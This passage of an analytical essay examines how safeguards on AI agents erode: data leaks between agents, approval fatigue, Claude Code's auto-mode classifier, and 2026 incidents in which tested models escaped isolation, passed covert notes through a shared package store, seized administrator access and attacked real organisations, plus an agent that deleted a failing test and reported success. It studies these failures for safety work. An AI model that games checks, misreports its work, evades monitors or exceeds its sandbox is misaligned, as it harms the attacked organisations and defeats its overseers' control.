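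Under Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of "fail-safe defaults", a system should deny access unless there is a reason to allow it. A check that returns no answer provides no such reason, so the harness should hold the action. But that would stop 10,000 mostly harmless actions a day, and engineers would soon be under pressure to let them through again. If time-outs were independent, retrying each failed check once would leave only 2,000,000 × 0.005² = 50 unchecked actions a day, few enough for a person to review. But time-outs caused by an overloaded server are not independent, and retrying the checks adds to the load.

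### Leaks between agents

*AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) tested what happens when a system gains internal channels. The researchers wrote 1,000 office tasks in healthcare, finance, law and corporate administration, and ran each with five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Every task ran once with a single agent and once with two, a coordinator and a worker. The typical task came with 29 pieces of sensitive information, of which the agents needed three. The researchers counted a leak whenever any piece the agents didn't need appeared in a channel.

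This produced 4,979 usable traces. With two agents, the final answer leaked in 27.2 percent of traces, compared with 43.2 percent with a single agent. But the shared memory leaked in 46.7 percent of the two-agent traces and the messages between agents in 68.8 percent. Splitting the work therefore made the visible output look safer while raising the share of traces with a leak somewhere to 68.9 percent. The researchers note that the two-agent version also had more structured prompts, which may explain some of the improvement in the answers.

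In 41.7 percent of all traces, an internal channel leaked but the final answer was clean. Since 68.9 percent of all traces leaked, an audit of final answers would miss about three in five of the traces that leaked (41.7 / 68.9). The paper understates the problem by presenting 41.7 percent as the share of violations that such an audit would miss, because that figure's denominator includes traces with no leak.

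El Yagoubi and colleagues say that they mainly measured oversharing, which breaks the principle of using no more data than a task needs and makes a later breach more likely. Most of these leaks are not breaches in the everyday sense, because no outsider sees the data. For example, a scheduling agent might pass a patient's full medical record to another agent in the same hospital.

The rates also depend heavily on the setting. Messages between agents leaked in 28.1 percent of traces with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 96.2 percent with Mistral Large. In a smaller test of four popular agent frameworks without any attacks, the rate was only 28 to 35 percent. The paper attributes the gap between this and the main result to attacks, which half of the 1,000 tasks included. But in its main experiment, messages leaked in 69.3 percent of traces without an attack and 66.3 percent of those with the strongest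 kind, so something else about the tasks or the set-up must account for the gap. Either figure may not apply to a company's own agents.

A filter on every channel would still miss most leaks if it recognised only fixed patterns. In a test on 1,000 labelled excerpts, patterns alone caught 18 percent of leaks, while patterns combined with a language model as judge caught 93 percent. Agents often paraphrased, for example by writing that a patient was being treated for diabetes instead of giving the diagnosis code. Adding the judge conflicts with Anderson's third requirement, because people can test a short list of patterns thoroughly but cannot test a model with seven billion parameters on everything it might read.

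### Replaying the traces

Li and colleagues used the same traces to test what different checks would have caught. They first filtered only the final answers. Then they checked each transfer of information, whether it was an answer, a message between agents or a note in shared memory. This check compared the content with a disclosure policy, removed anything forbidden and recorded the decision. The table shows the share of traces in which forbidden information remained.

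| Where it remained | No check | Filter on final answers | Check at each transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer | 27.2% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| Messages between agents | 68.8% | 68.8% | 3.3% |
| Shared memory | 46.7% | 46.7% | 2.7% |
| Either internal channel | 68.8% | 68.8% | 4.6% |
| Any of the three channels | 68.9% | 68.8% | 5.7% |

The filter on final answers removed about nine tenths of the leaks it targeted, but it lowered total exposure by only a tenth of a percentage point, because almost every trace with a leak in the answer also had one inside the system. A manager who saw only the first row of this table would think the filter had nearly solved the problem.

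Even the 5.7 percent total covers only three of the seven channels that AgentLeak defines. Another channel is the text that agents send to outside tools, where oversharing is most likely to become a real breach. El Yagoubi and colleagues measured this channel only on a sample of 100 tasks per model, and found that agents passed on sensitive information they should have withheld in 62 to 86 percent of them. The replay did not cover this channel, so the boiler company's delivery notes would have been missing from the table.

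### What the agents might have done instead

In the recordings, the worker received its message, with or without the patient's full record, and continued working. If a check had removed half of that message, the worker might have asked for the missing part, guessed it, used a tool to find it, or given up. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their replay does not model how agents would adapt.

The resulting error could be in either direction. If a check removes a diagnosis from the first message, the worker can't copy it into shared memory later, so a live check might have less to catch than the replay suggests. But an agent trying hard to finish its task might move the information to a channel without a check, which would make the replay too optimistic.

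The harm to the agents' work is even harder to see in a replay. Li and colleagues compared several policies for removing information. The strictest left no forbidden information exposed, but it also kept none of the permitted information in the final answers. A more balanced policy kept all the permitted information and left 1.7 percent of traces over the limit for forbidden exposure. However, they scored each policy on final answers that the agents had already written after seeing the forbidden information, so the replay can't show whether the agents could have written the same answers without it.

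A small live experiment by El Yagoubi and colleagues fills part of the gap. They ran 120 tasks in two agent frameworks with a program that masked forbidden information in messages and memory. Internal leaks fell from 31.5 to 2.4 percent, broadly in line with the replay. Task completion also fell, from 78.6 to 73.9 percent, mostly because some tasks required the agents to share information. With so few tasks, the true drop could be anywhere from about 1 to 8 percentage points. External leakage stayed at about 8 percent, so there is no sign that the agents moved the data elsewhere, although they report no separate figure for text sent to tools. In another 50 tasks, a ban on sharing any sensitive data reduced completion to between 35 and 65 percent.

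### Five places where a rule loses force

Li and colleagues locate constraint drift at five points where a system passes on a rule or the work that the rule governs. The table gives their examples, which concern coding agents, and the last column gives their proposed response to each mode.

| Mode | Example | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Memory drift | "Do not delete outside auth" becomes "clean up irrelevant files" | Refuse actions based on an outdated version of the rules |
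| Authority drift | Permission to read files turns into permission to edit live settings | Give each agent a signed permission with a fixed scope |
| Information-flow drift | A secret access key ends up in an internal message | Label sensitive data and check the label before each transfer |
| Accountability drift | The log shows that an agent deleted a file, but not why it was allowed to | Record the rules, permission and evidence at the moment of action |
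| Utility-induced drift | An agent deletes a failing test and reports success | Keep runs that break rules out of the comparison during training |

Memory drift includes the loss of rules in summaries. Authority drift covers the sub-agent with the borrowed login, and information-flow drift covers the courier's form. The modes can overlap and cause one another, so Li and colleagues offer them for diagnosing failures, not as a complete classification. Their replay tests only the remedies for information flow and accountability.

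### Rules as signed data

The proposed system, Constraint State Governance, moves safety-critical rules out of the conversation and stores them as data. Each rule has a version number, an expiry date, a priority, a scope, a test that a program can run, and a digital signature to show that nobody has altered it. The system combines the rules in force with the agents' permissions, the labels on sensitive data and any withdrawn permissions, then computes a hash of the result, a short fingerprint that changes whenever any of the data changes.

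An agent that wants to take a critical action has to submit the fingerprint it is working from. The harness estimates what the action would read, write, delete or disclose, and lets it proceed only if every part of this condition holds:

admit = current rules ∧ valid permission ∧ within scope ∧ allowed data flow ∧ all rule tests passed ∧ sufficient evidence

Here ∧ means "and", so a single failure blocks the action. The harness then logs the decision. Each new log fingerprint r depends on the previous one and on the latest entry e:

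rₜ₊₁ = H(rₜ ‖ H(eₜ))

H is the hash function, and ‖ joins two pieces of data. Changing an old entry also changes every hash after it, which makes the alteration easy to detect.

If the boiler company had stored the supervisor's remark about repair firms as a new version of the customer data rule, compaction might still have removed the remark from the assistant's context. But if the assistant had been using the old fingerprint, the harness would have blocked the e-mail, and if it had been using the new one, the rule's test would have identified the repair firm as an outsider. Unlike pinning, this doesn't depend on whether the model treats the text in its context as true, but somebody still has to write the test.

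Saltzer and Schroeder asked what should happen when the owner of a file revokes access while someone is using it. Letting that person finish may expose sensitive data, and cutting them off may disrupt their work. Because it requires current rules, Constraint State Governance accepts the disruption, at least for critical actions.

With ordinary penalties, a run that breaks the rules can still outscore one that keeps them. For example, a run that gets ten points for finishing a task and loses five for deleting a test scores higher than a run that keeps the rules but fails and gets zero. Li and colleagues propose a training method that would compare only the runs that kept the rules, and penalise the others according to how far they broke them. Their comparison of policies on recorded traces shows that one can calculate which runs kept the rules, but they have not trained an agent this way,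 so they have not shown that agents would learn to behave better.

### Objections and replies

Some rules, such as "be careful with this data", don't translate into a test. Li and colleagues reply that a rule needs a test only if it determines whether a critical action may go ahead, and that other rules can remain as text or go to a person. Rules can also conflict, for example when auditors need records that privacy rules require the company to delete. The system would record which rule took priority instead of leaving the choice to an agent, but it would not resolve the conflict by itself. Both replies are reasonable, though they leave most of the difficult work to the people who write the tests and set the priorities.

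Checking every action could make agents too slow to be useful. Li and colleagues would therefore check only critical actions, such as disclosing data to outsiders, deleting files, delegating work, writing to memory and making sensitive tool calls. This is sensible, but somebody has to decide which actions are critical. A form for booking a courier probably looked harmless when the engineer added it, and such decisions can go out of date like any other part of the system.

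They also concede that the system may misjudge an action's effects, that labels may be incomplete and that an attacker may have compromised a tool. When effects are uncertain, they want the harness to isolate the action or refer it to someone else instead of quietly allowing it. They argue that once people have chosen and encoded a critical rule, the system should make that rule hard to lose, but they don't claim to prove that the whole system is safe.

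### The condition that a bypass breaks

Li and colleagues give a formal guarantee that if a critical action takes effect, the current rules allowed it, the agent had a valid permission, and the log contains the evidence. The guarantee assumes that nobody can forge a signature or find two pieces of data with the same fingerprint, that each rule's test is sound, and that every critical action goes through the check.

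The proof's last assumption is complete mediation, which means that an action can take effect only if the check has admitted it. This is no longer true when the engineer connects the booking tool directly to the courier's server. The assistant can then send the customer's door code even if the customer data rule is current and its signature is valid, because the check never runs.

The log would not reveal the problem either. Linked fingerprints can show that nobody has changed the entries, but not that the log includes every action. In the replay, every policy produced a valid log, including the one that checked only final answers and not the internal channels. To find the missing entries, the boiler company would have to compare its log with a record kept elsewhere, such as the courier's list of bookings.

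Every check depends on this assumption, so the weakness is not specific to Constraint State Governance. But signatures and version numbers can't make the assumption true. The company has to block other routes, for instance by giving only the checking program the passwords for the mail server and the courier's server. A tool that someone connected directly would then fail on its first booking, and the engineer would have to find out why. The block would last only until someone gave the tool its own password to save time.

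## Usage records of how people approve what agents do

A person can approve every action an agent takes without really scrutinizing any of them. Suppose the boiler company's approver gets 60 requests a day to e-mail unknown addresses, and one in 500 is a mistake. She sees a mistake about once every eight working days, and the harmless requests in between make close reading seem like a waste of time. She soon approves by reflex. To stop the interruptions, she may also click "always allow" for a whole group of addresses. That permission stays until somebody removes it, even though her attention might recover after a holiday.

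Researchers call this form of constraint erosion approval fatigue. The best records of it come from coding agents, because their software can log what users approve and when they step in.

### What users of Claude Code approve

In its manual mode, Claude Code asks for permission before it runs commands or changes files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93 percent of these prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97 percent. Neither page gives the number of prompts or the period covered, so the difference is not evidence of a trend.

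A high approval rate doesn't prove inattention either. If 97 percent of requests were harmless, a perfectly careful user would approve 97 percent. Users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents before starting work, which is more suggestive of inattention to permission prompts. A plan describes the work as a whole, whereas a permission prompt shows a single command and may be the hundredth that day. But people may also reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the two rates don't measure quite the same thing.

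Users' settings are better evidence, because they show which actions people no longer want to be asked about. According to Anthropic, by June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt, and the share was growing by about a percentage point a week. It also says that 5 percent allow every shell command and another 43 percent allow any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. It is unclear whether the last two figures are shares of all active users or only of those with a rule. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission prompts switched off.

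An "always allow" rule turns erosion into harness bypass, because one approval given out of fatigue opens a way around the harness in every later session. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a review of approval designs, observes that "always allow" options reduce fatigue only by widening what the harness allows without approval.

Approval prompts contribute to poor decisions. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of them the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt gave too little information for a proper decision. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains. These counts can't show that automatic approval is riskier than manual approval, because nobody knows how many sessions of each kind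 went well.

### More automatic approval and more interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how supervision changes with users' experience in interactive Claude Code sessions from late 2025 and early 2026. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude work without any manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in over 40 percent.

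More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9 percent of turns, compared with about 5 percent for users with around 10 sessions. Anthropic counts a turn from when Claude starts working until it finishes or asks a question, or the user stops it. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each step to watching the agent and stepping in when necessary. That would be sensible, since a developer who stops an agent as soon as it heads in the wrong direction may have more control than one who keeps clicking "yes".

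But users don't always interrupt as a safety check. The most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32 percent), followed by Claude being slow, stuck or excessive (17 percent). Users who have switched off approval prompts can refuse an action only by interrupting, so some interruptions replace rejections. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also have harder tasks.

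The most experienced users may also have been unusual from the start. Anthropic included only people who signed up after 19 September 2025 and published its results five months later, so anyone who reached 750 sessions had averaged about five a day.

Watching is also a poor substitute for approval when an action is quick and permanent. A developer can stop a long test run halfway, but the boiler company can't recall a sent e-mail. Asking first matters most for irreversible actions, which Anthropic estimated made up only 0.8 percent of the actions agents took through its public programming interface.

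### An independent record of coding sessions

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from developers who chose to publish their logs. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted 4.5 percent of turns. After about 46 percent of turns, the user's next message corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure.

These rates stayed roughly level from January to September 2026, although the share of sessions in which the agent wrote nearly all the committed code rose from under 20 percent to over 50 percent. This is evidence against a general collapse in users' attention in this group. Individual users may still have become less attentive, because new users kept joining and could have hidden a decline among the earlier ones.

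Users who check whether an agent's code works may not check whether it is safe. They pushed back about as often in other sessions as in those where the agent wrote nearly all the code. But an automatic scanner found 0.47 new potential vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines in the code from those mostly agent-written sessions, compared with 0.12 in code people wrote themselves.

Baumann and colleagues also found that Claude asked for clarification in only about 3 percent of turns, less often than users interrupted it, whereas Anthropic had found that Claude asked more often than users interrupted. The samples may explain the difference, since people who publish their logs are early adopters, and 16 percent of the sessions came from the project of the company that makes the logging tool. Sessions whose output the user abandoned left no log. The pushback figure is also approximate, because a small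 language model labelled the messages and agreed with human judges on 79 percent of test messages.

Both datasets suggest that people pay attention to plans. In SWE-chat, the tool call Claude makes when it finishes planning and asks to begin made up 0.1 percent of all tool calls but 14.7 percent of the last calls before an interruption. Some of these interruptions may be rejected plans.

### Fatigue or justified trust

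Users should check an agent less if it becomes more reliable, so a drop in checking does not by itself show that a safeguard has eroded.

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, tried to separate the two explanations. They studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) from AI agents over seven months. From the first half of each person's reviews to the second, the overall approval rate rose from 30.1 to 36.8 percent. Comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 per review in the earliest tenth of reviews to 0.79 in the latest tenth. Approval of human pull requests in the same projects fell over the same period, so reviewers were not becoming more lenient in general.

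Yu, Jia and colleagues favour habituation as the explanation, because the reviewers who became more approving also commented less. But better code would have the same effect, since it needs fewer corrections. They acknowledge that they had no measure of code quality and that the agents were updated during the period. They also found that a reviewer's experience predicted approval better than the date did, but each reviewer's experience grows with time, so the two are hard to separate.

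Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers and found no sign in any of 110 comparisons that those who gave agents more freedom had more safeguards in place. More safeguards would be expected if developers were replacing approval with other protections. Greater freedom went with more frequent approval without close review in 48 of 77 comparisons. Some developers may rely on watching the agent, since 57 percent said that they monitored its output and stepped in when needed.

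Developers who carefully reviewed the agent's code were not clearly more careful about approving its actions. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61 percent often approved at least one kind of action without a close look, compared with 67 percent of the rest, a difference that could easily be chance. The share was higher among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents (70 percent) than among those who didn't (43 percent). All of this is self-reported, and the sample was not representative.

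Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. They advise designers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, because people may approve out of fatigue. A harness that learned its rules from past approvals could otherwise keep allowing actions that people approved only because they were tired.

### Planting dangerous commands

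A better way to measure a safeguard is to give it something it should catch. Anthropic had a research company hire 1,053 professional testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which did nothing if approved. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it.

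Testers caught about 17 percent of the commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Approval fatigue could explain this drop. But unless Anthropic chose the position of the planted prompt at random, the drop could also reflect who was being tested, since people who get through 50 prompts may be the ones who click fastest. Testers missed about 83 percent of the commands even early in a session, so fatigue alone doesn't explain the failures.

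The testers worked in a test environment with nothing of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than developers protecting a real project. Anthropic also published the study to justify replacing manual approval with its own product. Still, Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan with a similar result. In a simulated day of supervising agents, 113 participants explicitly approved most of the actions that went too far.

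Nobody has published the same test for people who watch and interrupt, though that comparison would do the most to settle whether automatic approval means erosion. Researchers would plant harmless but clearly forbidden actions at random moments in people's real work over several months, and record how many each person caught and whether they caught them before the actions took effect. If approvers really catch only about one dangerous command in seven, watchers could match them without being very vigilant. If experienced watchers caught fewer planted actions than they had as beginners, they would be trusting the agent more than their attention justified, however often they interrupted.

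### A classifier in place of the approver

In Claude Code's "auto mode", a language model, rather than the user, approves actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced it as a research preview and recommended using it in isolated environments. In August 2026 Anthropic made it the default on several plans. This changes which component the other safeguards rely on, though it is not drift, because Anthropic decided on the change and announced it.

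The classifier works in two stages. The first makes a quick yes-or-no decision and errs towards blocking, and the second reasons carefully about whatever the first flags. Anthropic tested both stages on real tool calls by its employees, on dangerous actions agents attempted in real sessions, and on synthetic attempts to exfiltrate data.

| | Harmless actions blocked (of 10,000) | Real dangerous actions allowed (of 52) | Synthetic data leaks allowed (of 1,000) |
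|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes nearly all the false alarms but lets more of the dangerous actions through. With only 52 real cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9 to 30 percent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a request to "clean up" a pull request does not authorise overwriting the project's history.

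In the study with planted commands, the classifier blocked 89 percent of them. It blocked 800 that a tester had approved, while testers blocked 6 that it had allowed. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Among these, 6.3 percent of sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode involved serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. Users chose their own mode, so differences in their work could explain part of that gap.

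These results support replacing inattentive approval with the classifier, but they don't show that it is better than a careful person. Anthropic still recommends personal review for high-stakes changes to live systems. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports an 81 percent miss rate in a separate stress test, though the test used 128 deliberately ambiguous scenarios.

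A classifier could also make a human reviewer's job easier. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 20 are dangerous. At the rates for both stages, the classifier would block about 40 harmless actions and 17 dangerous ones. About three in ten of the blocked actions would be dangerous, compared with one in 500 of all actions, so someone who reviewed only the blocked ones should find it easier to stay alert.

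In auto mode, the harness usually returns the refusal to the agent with an instruction to find a safer method and not to work around the block. It asks the user after three refusals in a row or twenty in a session. If an agent made three independent attempts at the same dangerous result, at least one would get through 43 percent of the time at a 17 percent miss rate (1 − 0.83³). Real attempts would probably resemble one another, which would make this estimate too high.

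### What the classifier relies on

The classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they can't sway the decision, and removes tool results because they may contain hostile instructions. The classifier therefore doesn't receive restrictions written in documents the agent has opened. If a harness gave its classifier the same compacted history as the agent, neither would have a rule that the summary omitted.

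File edits inside the project skip the classifier because the user can review them later through version control. That is reasonable if the user does review them, but Wu and colleagues found that 69 percent of developers thought line-by-line review could not keep up with the code that agents produce.

The classifier also needs an accurate list of the servers and services a company trusts, and somebody has to update that list when they change. Updates to the classifier can also introduce new errors. After Anthropic strengthened it against a set of synthetic attacks, it was tested on a separate set, where it caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed but missed about 2 percent of those it had previously caught. An error in a shared classifier affects every user at once, whereas individual approvers make different mistakes.

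Old permissions can also take effect again when a user leaves auto mode. Auto mode suspends broad rules, such as permission to run any Python program, but keeps them in the user's settings. If a developer switches modes to review a risky change personally, the command may therefore run without any review because the developer chose "always allow" months earlier.

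## Incident reports from 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that models they were testing had broken into the systems of real organisations. Both companies and a British government institute later made further disclosures. In most of these cases the testers had deliberately switched off some safeguards, so safety depended more heavily on the rest, much as Uber's test car had come to depend on one operator. The remaining safeguards failed for different reasons, and the people responsible took from days to most of a year to find out.

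### An internet connection that nobody knew about

Developers assess how dangerous a model could be partly by having it attack test systems. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the model has to break into a machine on a fictional company's network and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The filters that normally block hacking would distort the results, so developers switch them off and let the model attack anything it finds, relying on isolation to keep real systems out of reach.

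Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes incidents in which that isolation was missing. Irregular, an outside company, built the exercises, and a misunderstanding between it and Anthropic left the test machines online. The prompt still described the exercise as a simulation with no internet access. In six runs, Claude broke into the systems of three real organisations. Claude Opus 4.7 obtained one company's credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of its data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems in the hour or so before the public registry removed it.

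The prompt relied on an isolation that didn't exist, which looks like component desynchronization. But that term implies a change, and Anthropic's account mentions no time when the machines were offline, so they may have been connected by mistake from the first day. The prompt's sentence about isolation probably made things worse, because it gave the models a reason to treat real companies as part of the exercise.

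Anthropic lists checks that might have caught the problem, including testing the network before the exercises began, watching the logs live and reading the transcripts more thoroughly afterwards, and says that both companies fell short. Each run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, so there was plenty of time to notice. The transcripts also contained clear evidence, because in all four runs against the same company, Opus 4.7 eventually wrote in its reasoning that the system was real, and then carried on. Anthropic managed to reach two of the targeted organisations, and neither had detected the activity.

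The earliest of these incidents dated from April and went unnoticed for at least twelve weeks. Anthropic began looking on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its own incident, and had identified all three by the next day. The delay was almost entirely because nobody had looked earlier.

That search was also incomplete. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, Anthropic found that it had missed a set of runs with internet access. They included a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts. A first pass picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The scan found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

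### A second look at the cause

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to "a harness and operational failure" than to a failure of the model's alignment. On that reading, Claude attacked real companies because it believed they were simulated. Anthropic changed its mind after a longer investigation. It now thinks the models read the evidence in ways that favoured continuing and were reckless in pursuing the task.

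The most useful evidence comes from reruns, in which researchers restarted a model partway through its transcript, edited its context and watched what it did next. This resembles restoring a missing rule to the context to test whether constraint erosion or a flawed goal caused a failure.

The results differed by model. Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise included it. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often, so missing information seems to have been a large part of the problem. Making it clearer to Mythos 5 that the internet was real changed little. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous, which a missing rule doesn't explain very well.

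The third model, an internal research system, had stopped its attack when it identified the target as real. In July, Anthropic cited this as a reason for cautious optimism. But the same model kept attacking in most of the reruns, so it may have stopped during the incident by chance.

The models' weakness doesn't excuse the open connection. Anthropic believes none of this would have happened if the machines had been offline. Also, none of the prompts specified which systems were in scope. The fairest account is probably that the isolation failed first, and then the models' judgment, which might have limited the damage, failed to varying degrees.

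Anthropic tested a new monitor, which reads a model's reasoning, and found from the old transcripts that it would also have missed the Mythos 5 incident. The model had written so often that everything was simulated that the monitor accepted the claim. A safeguard that relies on the model's account of its situation is not independent of the model, even if it is a separate component.

First reports can also be wrong about the damage. The July account described access to the database, and the later one adds that Opus 4.7 downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Anthropic says it was in a hurry to disclose and should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said.

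### The shared evaluator

The same partner built the exercises in all four incidents. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* therefore treats them as one problem in the evaluation supply chain rather than four separate model failures. That seems right, at least for the open connection. Four incidents with a common cause are much weaker evidence about AI systems in general than four unrelated ones would be.

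Developers other than Anthropic were exposed to similar problems, though how similar is less clear. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that OpenAI has referred to other incidents involving Irregular and the UK AI Security Institute, which OpenAI described as separate from the one at Hugging Face. The Next Web also mentions a Meta model that hacked a real company during a safety test. Neither source shows that the same misconfiguration was to blame.

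Developers who share an evaluator can all be exposed by the same mistake. Suppose five developers each hire a different evaluator, and each evaluator independently has a 10 percent chance of leaving a network open. The chance that all five developers are exposed is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. If they all hire the same evaluator, and it makes the same mistake for every client, the chance is 10 percent.

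Sharing leaves the average number of exposed developers at 0.5 and lowers the chance that at least one is exposed from 41 percent (1 − 0.9⁵) to 10 percent. It could also make repairs faster if the evaluator finds its own mistake, because it can then warn every client the same day. In this case, however, Anthropic found the problem and told Irregular on 27 July.

Divided responsibility probably mattered as much as the shared supplier. When one company builds a test network for another company's model, each can reasonably think that the other has checked the connection. The shared areas in Leplat's steelworks had the same weakness. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the company has since asked outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to commit to a set of practices.

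### The warnings before Hugging Face

OpenAI's incident differed in that its staff saw signs of trouble for weeks. The company was running ExploitGym, a test of whether models can find and exploit security flaws, again without the usual filters. Each agent was meant to work in its own container, cut off from the internet and from other agents. Agents got the software they needed from an internal package store.

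OpenAI's technical report shows that this isolation had a gap before anyone exploited a flaw. Many runs used the same login for the store, and agents could both read from it and write to it, so an agent could leave a note for another agent in a supposedly separate container. OpenAI had provided the store to supply software, and nobody had planned for it to carry messages, so no check covered them.

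Agents began leaving such notes in May. The table lists what OpenAI's people or monitoring tools noticed after that.

| Date | What they noticed | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | Agents exchanging notes and, in some cases, reaching the internet | Left the shared store in use |
| 27 June | Suspicious network activity, which responders traced to agents that were using the store to communicate | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
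| 4–5 July | An outage of the store, and then signs that agents had taken administrator control of it | Took the store offline, revoked the agents' logins and blocked the known weaknesses |
| 19 July | Unusual activity linked to an ExploitGym run | Stopped the test and, a day later, found evidence of a link to Hugging Face |

OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July. By the next day, agents had found another way to leave notes in the store and were on the internet again. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets.

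Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. Three days later, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had collected. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI learned of its role when it asked Hugging Face to revoke credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already done so.

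Discovery came nine days after the break-in began, twelve days after the agents returned to the internet on 8 July, and about eight weeks after a team first saw agents online without permission. The eight-week figure is the most relevant to how safeguards decay, because the isolation had already failed when the team saw them.

The June alert worked, and the responders correctly identified what the agents were doing. But OpenAI says that in early July neither the message board nor the significance of the agents' contact was apparent to the leaders responsible for incident detection and response. Better detection alone would not have solved this, because one part of the company had learned something that another part needed when the tests restarted. In Leveson's terms, the people in control had an outdated model of the process.

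The repairs of 5 and 6 July also reflected what the leaders knew. The repairs closed the weaknesses that agents had used and removed the shared login from new runs. Someone who thought the problem was a compromised server would have considered it fixed, but the agents were still not separated because the store could still hold messages.

The gap may also have had a lasting effect on the models. OpenAI says the research model behind most of the intrusion was in training while it had access to the message board and the internet. If using them helped it finish its tasks, training could have strengthened the habit, and closing the route later would not have removed it. The overlap in dates makes this plausible but doesn't prove it.

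Harness bypass, together with a slow response, is the safest label for this case. The advice on 27 June to let the test continue could be the first step in normalization of deviance, but OpenAI intervened after the outage instead of accepting the next warning too. The agents also exploited previously unknown flaws, so part of the case is closer to an attack than to drift, although the attackers were agents the company itself was testing.

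OpenAI writes that security gaps often come from "several seemingly unrelated changes over days or weeks". This describes drift well, but OpenAI offers it as general advice about production systems, not as a finding about this incident. The company does say that its controls reflected its understanding of the threat at the time. If the models improved while the controls stayed much the same, the controls no longer matched the models' abilities, even if no one had changed the controls.

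The evidence for the early warnings all comes from OpenAI's own report. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another independent research group, to examine only the period from 7 to 13 July, which excludes May, June and the outage. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several signs, but it draws on OpenAI's report, so it isn't independent evidence. Still, a company is unlikely to invent warnings that it failed to act on.

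The intrusion is weak evidence of how OpenAI's products behave. The company later measured how often a model attacked infrastructure during ExploitGym, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's harness and prompt. The measurement is OpenAI's own, but it fits the view that a system's safety depends on its harness as well as its model.

### A filter that was off for eleven months

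A safeguard can be missing for a long time without dramatic results. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes one such case from Anthropic's August risk report. In May 2025, Anthropic introduced filters that stop Claude from helping anyone build a biological weapon, but until April 2026 they did not run on the platforms where contractors chat with models and rate the answers. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges.

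A software flag meant only for internal use had switched off the filters for other traffic, a failure similar to that of the boiler company's exempted test account. Outside vendors, not Anthropic, had vetted the contractors, and according to the report, many vendors could not have screened out a person looking for help with such a weapon.

The same flag also switched off logging, so no reviewer could notice the missing filter by reading the logs. A dashboard that counted blocked requests would have shown nothing odd, because this traffic never reached it. To find the gap, someone would have had to list every route to the model and check whether the filter ran on each. Anthropic's first risk report, in February 2026, could have included this check, but it "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". Anthropic has since raised its assessment of the February risk from very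 low to low.

Anthropic went back through the raw transcripts, using Claude Sonnet 5 to flag harmful biological content in everything the users had written. The model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and 378 came from exercises in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 of the 378 chosen at random, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

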